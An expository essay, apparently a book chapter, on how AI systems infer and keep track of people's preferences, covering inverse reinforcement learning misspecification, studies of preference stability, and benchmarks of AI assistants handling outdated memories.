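In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe other wrong assumptions that lead a system to infer the wrong preferences. The system may be mistaken about which actions a person could take, what she knew, or what she was planning. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a system that assumes she knew it was closed may infer that she likes walking. A system may also infer that a person who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys resetting passwords.

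In Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because delay gains her nothing. Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. One assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she did the work, the model fitted her whole record with a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and pleasures. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

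If Rosa puts off ringing her sister for a week, a robot using the first model might cancel the weekly reminder just when she needs it.

Steinhardt and Evans explain why good predictions are weak evidence of a good preference model. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about her plan may score lower. Choosing the model that predicts best would then mean choosing the wrong goal. They suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as what she does on day 100.

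### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Some wrong assumptions about behaviour do no damage. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved which ones the common models can tolerate, given unlimited data. The noisy-choice model tolerates any error in b. If the robot assumes b = 1 when Rosa's true value is 2, it gets the size of her preferences wrong but still ranks all courses of action correctly. This holds as long as the robot is choosing for Rosa alone, with one b for all her choices. At the shared lunch, the error can do damage because the size of her preferences matters.

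Unlike a model that assumes perfect choice, the noisy-choice model also tolerates some errors about the pattern of Rosa's mistakes. Suppose she usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, so that serious mistakes are as common as trivial ones. The formula describes her badly, but a robot using it will still learn a reward function with the correct best actions.

Errors about time and consequences are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong discount rate (the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay), or a wrong account of what actions lead to, can change which actions come out best. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that even small errors of this kind can have large effects, contrary to their earlier expectation. It measured the distance between reward functions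 on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can produce a distance of at least 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

In an invented example, a candidate reward function subtracts 90 points when Rosa places an order and adds 100 one step later, when it arrives. At a discount rate of 0.9, the 100 points are worth 90 when she orders, so the two amounts cancel and do not affect her behaviour. If the true rate is 0.91, ordering gains 1 point. With amounts of 9,000 and 10,000, ordering gains 100, which outweighs any difference between soup and fish. At 0.9, amounts of any size in this ratio cancel, so observing her behaviour cannot rule them out.

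The theorem covers the worst case, so it gives little indication of how large the error would be for an ordinary household. A designer could exclude reward functions with huge entries that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this general kind, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the person's true reward function. Their results are a good reason to test a learned model in new circumstances before relying on it, but they don't show that learning from behaviour usually fails.

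### Unlimited data and human error

In a post on the same forum, Christiano argues that the main difficulty would remain even with perfect data. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers this problem wide open, and thinks cognitive science might eventually show that it has no well-defined answer.

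For Rosa, the table might show that she forgets her tablets on Sundays when her daughter visits. A robot that copied her perfectly would forget them too. To help her, it has to treat the forgetting as a mistake and the visit as something she wants, but the table doesn't label either one. Predicting her more accurately would only make the robot a better copy of her. To decide when to act differently from her, the robot needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano expects to be about as hard to write as a complete model of her behaviour.

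He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple account of their errors is good enough. His example is driving from one place to another, and choosing between soup and fish is probably another. Whether the robot should talk Rosa out of lending money to a neighbour is not a narrow task. The case for inferring preferences from behaviour is strongest for decisions where a mistake does the least harm.

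### Replies

Designers can state their assumptions about human error explicitly, and better assumptions help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors. It also cites an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the pattern of human errors from data, which ran into considerable practical difficulties.

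*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the assumptions more specific for language models trained on human judgements. It lets b vary with the response being judged, whereas earlier methods used one value throughout or varied it by annotator or type of feedback. A low b makes a judgement count for less, which is appropriate if a bias probably influenced it, but the designer still has to decide which judgements those are.

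*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to choose well, and shows that what a system can learn about her preferences depends heavily on how it assumes she chooses. If the system assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn her preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the other actions. If it assumes noisy choice, it can limit the error in its estimate of her whole reward function. But according to the paper, a perfect noisy chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, and real people don't.

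Another response is to collect several kinds of feedback. A demonstration shows only that a person prefers one course of action to others with the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons therefore leave less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections. The proof assumes that every answer is correct and every relevant feature is known, so it addresses unidentifiability but not misspecification. Experiments can have a similar limitation. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulated corrections by running several expert programs from the same starting point and keeping the best attempt if it beat the original. Corrections produced this way are more reliable than Rosa's will be.

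Changing the situation may reveal more than observing the same one for longer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines people who learn more from good news than from bad. Such a person can behave exactly like an unbiased person in an environment with differently scaled rewards, so passive observation cannot identify the bias. The paper suggests intervening instead, which for Rosa could be as simple as offering Greek food from a restaurant that delivers on time.

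The robot can also remain uncertain about why a person made a choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with several sources of error, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier choices and occasional lapses. The estimate of what the chooser wants then reflects the uncertainty about what caused the choice. The paper demonstrates the method on language models playing games over several rounds, so it does not show that the method works for people.

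Suppose the robot in the restaurant example gives a probability of 0.5 each to Rosa disliking Greek food and to her disliking waiting, and a punctual Greek restaurant opens. Compared with ordering Italian, ordering Greek has an expected value of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, while asking Rosa first has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she answers reliably. The robot should therefore ask unless the harm of interrupting her is greater than 0.5. If it had already concluded that Rosa dislikes Greek food, it would have no reason to ask.

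This works only if the true explanation is among the candidates. A model that leaves out delivery time assigns no probability to a dislike of waiting. Uncertainty alone also does not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. If the robot assigns equal probability to Rosa being rational and anti-rational, every action has an expected value of zero, and her answers cannot change that.

The robot therefore needs an assumption about how Rosa makes mistakes, and an explicit model can store it where she can see it. For example, the robot might record that biscuits after ten at night count as a lapse, with the date and the remark it based this on. Rosa may reply that she enjoys the biscuits and only complained to please the carer.

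## What counts as a change of preference

Rosa let the robot put her daughter's evening calls through all summer, but in October she refused most of them. The robot's model of her preferences no longer predicts how she responds to these calls, although it may still be right about what she wants.

At least six explanations fit the refusals. Rosa may have come to value quiet evenings more than a chat, which would be a lasting change. She may never have enjoyed the calls and realised it only after a week without them, in which case she has learned what she wanted all along. Her preference may be the same and only her situation new. Perhaps she has always hated talking on the phone without her hearing aids, and now that it gets dark early she takes them out before the phone rings. She may have had a few bad nights, which would make the refusals noise. She may be responding to new wording, if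 a software update changed the question from "Your daughter is calling, shall I put her through?" to "Do you want to be disturbed?" Or the robot may have filled her evenings with audiobooks until she preferred them to conversation, which would be an induced change, a real change of preference that the system caused.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | She keeps refusing for weeks, whatever the wording and whether or not she has her hearing aids in | Replace the entry and keep the old one with its dates |
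| Learning what she wanted all along | She says the calls were never welcome, and the old call log agrees | Replace the entry and recheck everything the robot inferred from it |
| New situation | She accepts again when she has her hearing aids in | Keep the preference and add the condition |
| Noise | She accepts and refuses in no pattern, and contradicts herself within the hour | Keep the entry and go on watching |
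| Wording | She accepts again when the old question returns | Go back to a neutral question and discount the answers to the loaded one |
| Induced change | The refusals began after the robot changed its own behaviour, and fade when it stops | Ask a person to review the change before updating |

The robot can test whether wording or situation is the cause by changing one thing at a time. It can go back to the old question for a few evenings, or ask the daughter to ring at five, before the hearing aids come out. Noise takes longer to rule out. Suppose Rosa has always refused one call in five, for no lasting reason. The chance that she refuses the next three calls is only 0.8%, but the chance that she refuses three in a row at some point in a month of 30 calls is about 17%. A robot that looks for such runs will therefore sometimes find one when her preference hasn't changed.

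Rosa's future behaviour can't show whether her preference has changed for good or the robot misread it all along, because she would refuse the calls either way. The evidence has to come from the summer calls. If they lasted 40 minutes and she sometimes rang back, she probably enjoyed them, but if she ended each one after three minutes, she probably didn't. The difference doesn't matter for tonight's call, but it does matter for whatever else the robot concluded from the summer. Suppose it inferred from the calls that Rosa likes company in the evening, and suggested that a neighbour drop in on Thursdays. That inference is merely out of date if she used to enjoy the calls, but was wrong from the start if she never did.

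Whether a person's preference has changed or only their situation depends partly on how one describes the situation. Stigler and Becker (1977) treated tastes as stable and attributed apparent changes to a person's accumulated experience with a good. On that view, a summer of phone calls has changed Rosa's situation but not her taste. Almost any change of preference can be described this way if the situation may include the person's whole history. A workable rule for a robot is to count something as part of the situation if the robot can observe it and it could reverse. Hearing aids qualify, and so does new information. If Rosa refuses calls because she wrongly believes that they cost her daughter money, the robot should tell her that they are free and leave its record of her preference unchanged.

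When a robot mistakes a temporary situation for a lasting change of preference, the mistake can be hard to undo. As with the Greek restaurant, if the robot starts turning the calls away without asking Rosa, it may never learn that she would welcome them again in spring.

### How often people contradict themselves

To judge whether October's refusals are unusual, the robot needs to know how much people's answers vary anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a moral question by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions of the patients covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, past drinking and past violent crimes.

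Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes switched between sides of the screen, so that people would not remember them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

On the repeated cases, people changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time. They changed them less often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split. Fixed preferences with some noise would produce much the same pattern. In the noisy-choice model with b = 1, a person picks the worse option 6% of the time when the better option has an advantage of about 2.8, and 20% when it has an advantage of about 1.4.

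Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are more than random noise, because they were more common among people who found a case difficult, weighed many features or took longer to answer. That evidence seems insufficient, since the noisy-choice model already predicts more reversals in close cases. The paper's measure of difficulty also comes from weights fitted to the same person's other answers, so somebody who answers erratically gets small weights, which make every case look close.

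The repeats within a session could help distinguish noise from a change of preference, since few people revise their moral views in 20 minutes. If answers differ as much within a session as between sessions, the differences are probably noise. The paper's measure of stability pools repeats within a session with repeats between sessions.

The researchers also looked for changes in how people reach their decisions. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement between two sessions fell as the time between them grew, though only slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12). The researchers then divided people at the median of each kind of stability, which gave four groups:

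| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Went on using many features and shifted weight between them |

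Keswani and colleagues identify three possible mechanisms. People with stable answers simplify by giving more weight to the feature they consider most important. People with unstable answers but stable models hardly change how they decide, but contradict themselves because they are weighing many features at once. People whose answers and models are both unstable revise how much weight they give each feature, or answer partly at random.

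The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Dividing people at the median labels about half of them unstable, however steady they all are. A model that fits eight weights to only 60 answers will also vary between sessions even when the person doesn't. And the paper measures shifts in weight by a running total that can only rise, even if someone's weights just fluctuate around a fixed point. The 153 people in the last group may therefore include some who reconsidered the value of a life-year and others who clicked carelessly. They answered faster than people with unstable answers and stable models, which is some evidence of carelessness.

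The prediction errors are better evidence of change. A model trained on each person's own answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both, and 11 points more often than for people unstable in only one. High error alone could be noise, but error from noise should stay constant over time, while error from real change grows as the training data age. For people unstable in both respects, error grew with the number of questions since training when the model was trained on session one, three or four, and the result for session two fell just short of significance. Some of their instability therefore looks like drift, although growing boredom could also cause drift.

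A language model (GPT-2) fine-tuned on half of all the responses, pooled across people, made more errors in every group than the personal models did.

The participants who relied on one feature in later sessions show why a system needs to know the reason for a change. A hospital should prefer their earlier, fuller judgements if they simplified because they were tired, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices are the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems which learn from choices also need to collect people's reasons. However, stated reasons don't always match choices. When people who had finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, those with stable answers tended to credit more features than their choices reflected, though the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

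The participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients. The study lasted up to two weeks, and those who completed every session took a little over eight days on average. Transplant doctors might be more consistent, and preferences might change more over a year. Rosa also hears from her daughter after she refuses, whereas nobody in the study faced consequences for their decisions.

### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

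In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and asked about ordinary things such as food, exercise, daily rhythms and planning. They mainly wanted to test whether language models detect that a user's old preference no longer holds. The test needed simulated users whose preferences change about as often as real people's, so they collected panel data from people and released it with the test.

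The panel contains 83,024 ratings from 160 people, who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those as well. Two weeks later they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six again.

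Both surveys included all six ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. For 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

The share of events that count as changing preferences depends heavily on the definition. It is 70% with a threshold of one point, 46% with two and 7% with four. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes. They left out events after which all six ratings moved that far, because a life event in their simulation alters two to five preferences.

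The figure also doesn't show that the events caused the shifts. Suppose each rating has a 13% chance of moving three points for no lasting reason, independently of the others. Then about 18% of events would meet the criterion even if no event had any effect. The released data could help to test whether 13% is realistic, because they include events that people cancelled or postponed. If ratings moved almost as much after a cancelled holiday as after a real one, the holiday had little effect on them.

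A two-week difference may not last, either, so the 17.5% counts only possible preference changes. Later surveys still included questions about the preferences tied to earlier events, so the panel data can also help show whether the differences lasted.

Letting people pick the six preferences they thought the event might affect probably raised the figure, because these were more likely to change than six chosen at random. The figure may still be too low for somebody like Rosa, because the study covered only planned experiences, which exclude falls, bereavements and sudden illness. The participants were also very different from her. All but one were under 40, about seven in eight had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and about the same proportion worked in data annotation or AI training.

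Still, the panel supports a modest rule for the robot. After a hospital stay or a new hearing aid, it should recheck the entries that might be affected, but not overwrite them without asking. Even among preferences that people had picked as likely to change, fewer than one event in five was followed by a shift of this size and pattern.

### Treatment wishes near the end of life

Medical researchers have a practical reason to study whether preferences last. A patient may write down which treatments she would refuse, and doctors may consult the document years later, when she can no longer speak. The document is useful only if her wishes have stayed the same or she has kept it up to date.

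*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) is a systematic review of 59 studies that measured people's preferences about end-of-life treatment more than once. Twenty-four of the studies gave enough data to calculate the share of preferences, or of people, that remained stable, and in 17 of those, more than 70% of preferences did. Seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older people without a serious illness, and people who had already planned their care were also more consistent. Wishes to forgo a treatment were more stable than wishes to receive one. Nine studies examined changes in health and found no consistent link with changes in preference. The review gives no overall estimate because the studies differed too much in their questions, intervals and definitions of stability to combine.

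A more recent review, Murali, Poco and Malhotra's *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of those studies at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The researchers therefore recommend that care planning prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded in advance.

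Much of the disagreement may come from how the reviews count changes. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable if she changed her preference at least once during a study, and the more often she is asked, the more chances she has to do so. A patient with a fixed preference who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time has an 18% chance of giving different answers if she is asked twice. If she is asked seven times, the maximum in these studies, the chance that her answers are not all the same is 52%, so about half of such patients would be classed as unstable although none had changed her mind.

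The review's analysis fits this account. Among the 15 studies of good quality, the share of patients who changed their preferences rose by about seven percentage points with each additional assessment. The length of follow-up made no detectable difference, whereas longer studies should find more change if patients were steadily acquiring new preferences. But fifteen studies are too few to rule out such steady change, and moods that come and go would produce the same pattern as noise.

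Murali and colleagues do report influences that random error would not explain. In some of the studies, changes in preference were associated with patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. Patients who come to understand their prognosis better may often be applying the same preference to new information. For example, a woman who wants to be at home with her family might accept another round of chemotherapy while she expects it to give her years, then refuse it for the same reason when she learns that it will probably give her weeks in hospital.

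The review found that broad goals like hers changed as often as choices of treatment, so a system can't simply store the goal and work out the choice from it. A stored goal can still help the robot interpret a new choice, but the system needs to record the dates of both.

Some of a person's preferences can also last longer than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people rated the importance of six aims over 24 weeks. The importance of extending life was stable for 61% of them, while the importance of staying independent and of being comfortable was each stable for 86%. A single estimate of how changeable Rosa's preferences are would therefore be a poor guide to any particular entry. Her wish to stay independent may need checking less often than her view on resuscitation.

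### Whether people can predict their own changes

The robot could ask Rosa how long an entry is likely to hold, but people tend to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Economists call this projection bias, a term from Loewenstein and colleagues (2003). If Rosa promises in October that she will never want another evening call, her promise is good evidence of what she wants at the time, but weaker evidence of what she will want in May.

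Quoidbach and colleagues (2013) described a related pattern, the "end of history illusion", in which people report having changed more over the past decade than they expect to change over the next. People may be underestimating future change, as the name implies, or misremembering how much they have changed. Someone who exaggerates how different she was ten years ago would show the same gap even if she predicted the next ten years perfectly. Comparing one group's memories with another group's forecasts cannot show which is wrong. It is better to record people's predictions and then ask the same people again when the time comes.

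In the 13-week panel, participants predicted their own ratings for every later survey, and could explain any rating that differed from an earlier forecast by two points or more. Li and colleagues point out that these data can test for projection bias, which should make people's forecasts change less over time than their actual ratings. Thirteen weeks is too short to test a claim about decades, but it is a realistic interval for a robot deciding when to ask again. The robot could keep a smaller record of the same kind. If Rosa's forecasts about food usually hold but her forecasts about company don't, the robot can rely on what she predicts about food and ask her again about company.

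### Preferences that people construct when asked

All six explanations assume that Rosa has a preference about evening calls before the phone rings. Many psychologists doubt this. On the view associated with Slovic (1995), people often construct a preference when they choose, from whatever the situation brings to mind. Rosa may have no stored preference about calls at eight o'clock. When the robot asks, she may think of her daughter's voice or of how tired she is, and the wording of the question can determine which.

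If that is right, two of the explanations make less sense. The robot cannot remove the effect of the wording to find the true answer, because any other wording would also help to construct the answer. And Rosa cannot discover what she wanted all along if she had no preference to discover. When she says that the summer calls were never welcome, she may be forming a view of them for the first time.

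The idea that people construct their preferences as they choose also allows a kinder reading of those who simplified their kidney decisions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of them may have started with complicated judgements and settled into a simpler rule as they made more choices. If so, their first answers were not yet firm preferences, and a system should give more weight to the later ones. Whether to respect Rosa's earlier or later wishes is a larger question, but the people making kidney decisions may hardly have had an earlier preference to respect.

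The view has limits, since people do not make up their answers from nothing each time. In the kidney study, participants gave the same answer to an unfamiliar question roughly 80 to 94% of the time, even though the researchers kept rearranging the features, so whatever people construct their answers from must be fairly stable. The theory is also more plausible for new or close choices than for familiar ones. Rosa, for example, has eaten soup for seven decades and already knows whether she likes it.

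A preference model can allow for preferences that people construct when asked by storing the question along with the answer. For choices that matter, the robot can ask in two different ways on different days. If the answers agree, it has some reason to treat the preference as settled. Suppose Rosa welcomes a call when the robot says who is ringing, but refuses when it mentions being disturbed. Averaging the two answers would give a mild liking for calls, which she has never expressed. Recording that she has no settled view would be more accurate. The robot could then say who is calling and let her decide each evening.

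## How a correct model goes out of date

In March, the robot correctly listed Rosa's quiet hours as two to four, when she napped. By September she had given up her nap, but the robot still turned away her daughter's calls during those hours. Its model of her was stale, meaning that it had been correct when the robot made it but no longer was.

A check in March would not have revealed the problem, because the entry was correct then. The entry is still an accurate record of the past, so if a doctor asks how Rosa was sleeping last spring, the robot should mention the nap. *PACMI* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, counts the use of an outdated memory as an error only if the answer presents it as current.

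### How long a record is worth using

Suppose that preferences of some kind change at a constant rate r, so that in each short period the same fraction of the records that are still right goes wrong. A record of age t is then still right with probability exp(−rt). Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is right and does harm H if it is wrong, while ignoring it is worth zero. The expected value of acting on the record is

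B × exp(−rt) − H × (1 − exp(−rt))

This is positive as long as exp(−rt) is greater than H/(B + H). Solving for t gives the age at which the robot should stop using the record:

t = ln(1 + B/H) / r

At r = 0.35 a year, about 30% of records become incorrect within a year. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, a record needs at least a 50% chance of being right, so the robot can use it for about two years. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the record needs at least a 90% chance, and the robot can use it for less than four months.

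| Rate of change per year | H = B | H = 3B | H = 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 2.9 years | 13 months |
| 0.35 | 2.0 years | 10 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 3.5 months | 5 weeks |

So an old note about Rosa's favourite radio station may still be worth following even if an equally old note about who may see her pictures is not. The rates in the table are invented. Measuring real rates would mean asking the same people repeatedly over years, and the 13-week panel is short for that.

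The formula assumes that the record was right at first. If the record had only a 90% chance of being right on the first day, its useful life at H = B and r = 0.35 falls from 24 months to about 20, and at H = 9B it is never worth using. The formula also assumes that a changed preference stays changed, which is wrong for seasonal preferences, and that no new evidence arrives after the record is made. If Rosa chooses soup herself every week, the robot should count the record's age from her latest choice. If the robot orders soup by default and she eats it without comment, that is weaker evidence.

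When a robot ignores a record, it falls back on some default, so the value of ignoring the record is rarely exactly zero. If that default does half as much harm as a wrong record, the two years in the table become about four. But a stale record can be worse than none, as *When Memory Lies* (2026) found for agents in spatial tasks.

The robot can also ask. If H = B and the loss from an interruption is a tenth of B, asking is better than relying on the record once the record has a 10% chance of being wrong. At r = 0.35, that happens in less than four months, long before the record becomes useless.

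The least realistic assumption is that preferences change at a constant rate. An event often changes several of them at once, and then a record's age is a poor indicator of whether it is still correct.

### Changes that nobody mentions

Suppose Rosa tells the robot that her doctor has diagnosed high blood pressure and wants her to eat less salt. She doesn't mention the shopping, but tinned soup is salty, so the robot's entry for soup, one of its best supported, is now unreliable. If the entry is six months old, an estimate based only on its age would give it an 84% chance of being right. That estimate is far too high for soup after the diagnosis, though still reasonable for the radio station.

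An event in someone else's life can also make the robot's model of Rosa out of date. If her daughter takes a job with night shifts, the robot should recheck its entries about evening calls and about when to send pictures, even though neither woman has mentioned them.

Rosa may like salty soup as much as ever, in which case only her situation has changed. The robot should stop ordering the soup either way, but it should suspend the entry rather than delete it, since a low-salt version might suit her. An explicit model can store this kind of dependency. For example, the soup entry could include a note that it applies only if Rosa has no dietary restrictions, so that a new restriction flags it for review. Designers can anticipate the obvious links, but most would miss less obvious ones, such as the effect of a new hearing aid on Rosa's choice of films.

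*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unannounced change. In a direct conflict, which the paper calls co-referential, the old and new statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one part of a person's life undermines a belief about another part. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg playing basketball, and the assistant has to infer that the user can't cycle for now.

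### Reported cases

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told a chatbot about his wife and children. After the couple separated, he had to tell the chatbot so that it would leave her out of a future trip. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* reports that the chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a day at work. His correction fixed the outdated fact, but the chatbot used the new one where it wasn't relevant.

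Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists missed life changes and overlooked corrections among the known limitations of the feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps. In its hypothetical examples, Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommends a steakhouse a week after the user said he doesn't usually eat steak.

Some outdated entries make an assistant leave things out, which is harder to notice. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and for months the tool filtered it out without showing an error. Colleagues kept emailing him papers the tool should have found, and eventually he read its memory file. Rosa's afternoon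 calls are a similar case, because she can't notice that a call is missing if she never hears about it.

In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions described memories that had stayed active for too long, including one of a cold from weeks earlier. One participant would have preferred the companion not to remember a passing mood at all, but said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough." For moods, a time limit set by the user is probably better than any a designer could estimate.

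### Noticing a change and acting on it

Such anecdotes don't show how often assistants fail. Chao and colleagues built STALE to measure this under controlled conditions. For each of its 400 scenarios, language models wrote a statement by a user, a later statement that undermines it without openly contradicting it, and a short conversation around each statement. Researchers then reviewed and edited the results. The two conversations appear in order among 48 unrelated ones, for a total of about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

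Each scenario comes with three requests. In the first, the assistant has to say whether the old belief still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that it does and is for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an everyday request that mentions neither statement, such as one for a commuting plan for the week.

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of these tests, and GPT-5.4 passed 15.7%. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype memory called CUPMem. When a new conversation arrives, CUPMem reviews the stored beliefs that the conversation might affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, and marks any that are outdated or unresolved. It runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that scored 8.7% without CUPMem.

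| Request | Kind of conflict | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old belief still hold? | Direct | 92% | 35% | 91% |
| | Propagated | 69% | 9% | 89% |
| Request that assumes the old belief | Direct | 30% | 2% | 78% |
| | Propagated | 14% | 2% | 75% |
| Everyday request | Direct | 71% | 29% | 32% |
| | Propagated | 55% | 17% | 43% |
| Average | | 55.2% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

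Gemini usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but accepted it when a request assumed it was true. CUPMem was much better at rejecting false assumptions but worse than Gemini at everyday requests. Everyday requests matter most for a household robot, because Rosa is more likely to say "order dinner" than to ask whether the soup entry is still valid. As with the retracted entries in HabitusMem, a correct record did not reliably lead to a correct action.

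In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) offer the explanation that an answer can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. A list of weekend outings around Seattle need not say that the user lives there, so a program that checks the answer's claims against memory may find nothing wrong. When they had GPT-5.5 look for the outdated belief in draft answers, it found the belief in 88% of drafts that answered a direct question and in all of those that responded to a false assumption, but in only 38% of drafts that responded to an everyday request.

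Their own program also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and checking whether the draft fits each current value. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts from retrieved excerpts, this raised the STALE score from 39.5% to 73.6%. But the program also rewrote 80% of answers when nothing had changed, mostly by adding questions to confirm what the user wanted. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE, so it seems better for users who dislike interruptions.

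STALE alone would not have revealed this excessive caution, because every scenario contains a change. A system that doubted every old record would do well on the first two kinds of request. Some of the propagated conflicts are also debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds that relentless dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. The grading of direct questions partly allows for this, since it accepts an answer that treats the old belief as possibly out of date.

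Preferences and values are only one of STALE's ten topic areas. The others include health, location and daily routine, so the scores reflect how well a system tracks a person's circumstances more than how well it tracks what the person wants.

### Working out the new preference

Li and colleagues ran the 13-week panel for HorizonBench, which tests preferences specifically. Three language models generated six months of conversations with an assistant for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes several of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, which later conversations may or may not reveal.

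In one example, a restaurant owner upset about a break-up asks the assistant for comforting stories. After a fire, a heritage award and other events, the simulation records that she now prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model being tested has to choose the most suitable of five replies. One tells her a story, the kind of reply she used to like, and another gives her three steps for the morning.

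The version revised in November 2026 has 4,245 questions, and the preference has changed in 59% of them. Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. When the models answered a question about a changed preference incorrectly, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average. Errors spread evenly across the four wrong answers would give 25%. All 25 models were above that figure, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin.

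The excess is small, however, and varies widely between question sets. The average was 38.2% on the questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, but 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets, which together make up about three-quarters of the test. Models were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Most of their errors therefore seem to come from problems that affect both kinds, such as finding a preference in a long history and recognising which reply fits it.

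A separate test of 200 questions provides better evidence of a failure to update. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which are newer than any of the 25 models, and gave them only the conversations relevant to each question, so they no longer had to search. Astra scored 27% and Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11, so some of their errors came from failing to infer the change from the conversations.

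But Astra still got about half the questions wrong, even though the added sentence almost states the answer. In another check, the two models labeled single replies with the preference each one reflected. Each model's labels matched the benchmark's on about 82% of the replies, so some of the remaining errors may be about which preference a reply reflects rather than what the user prefers.

The researchers filtered the questions for difficulty, so none of these scores is an everyday error rate. They showed 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the conversation history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This filter removes questions that a model could answer from the replies alone. It also leaves many questions in which the reply that looks best is wrong, which helps explain why GPT-5 scored 13.5%, well below guessing. When Li and colleagues also included questions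 that only three or four of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

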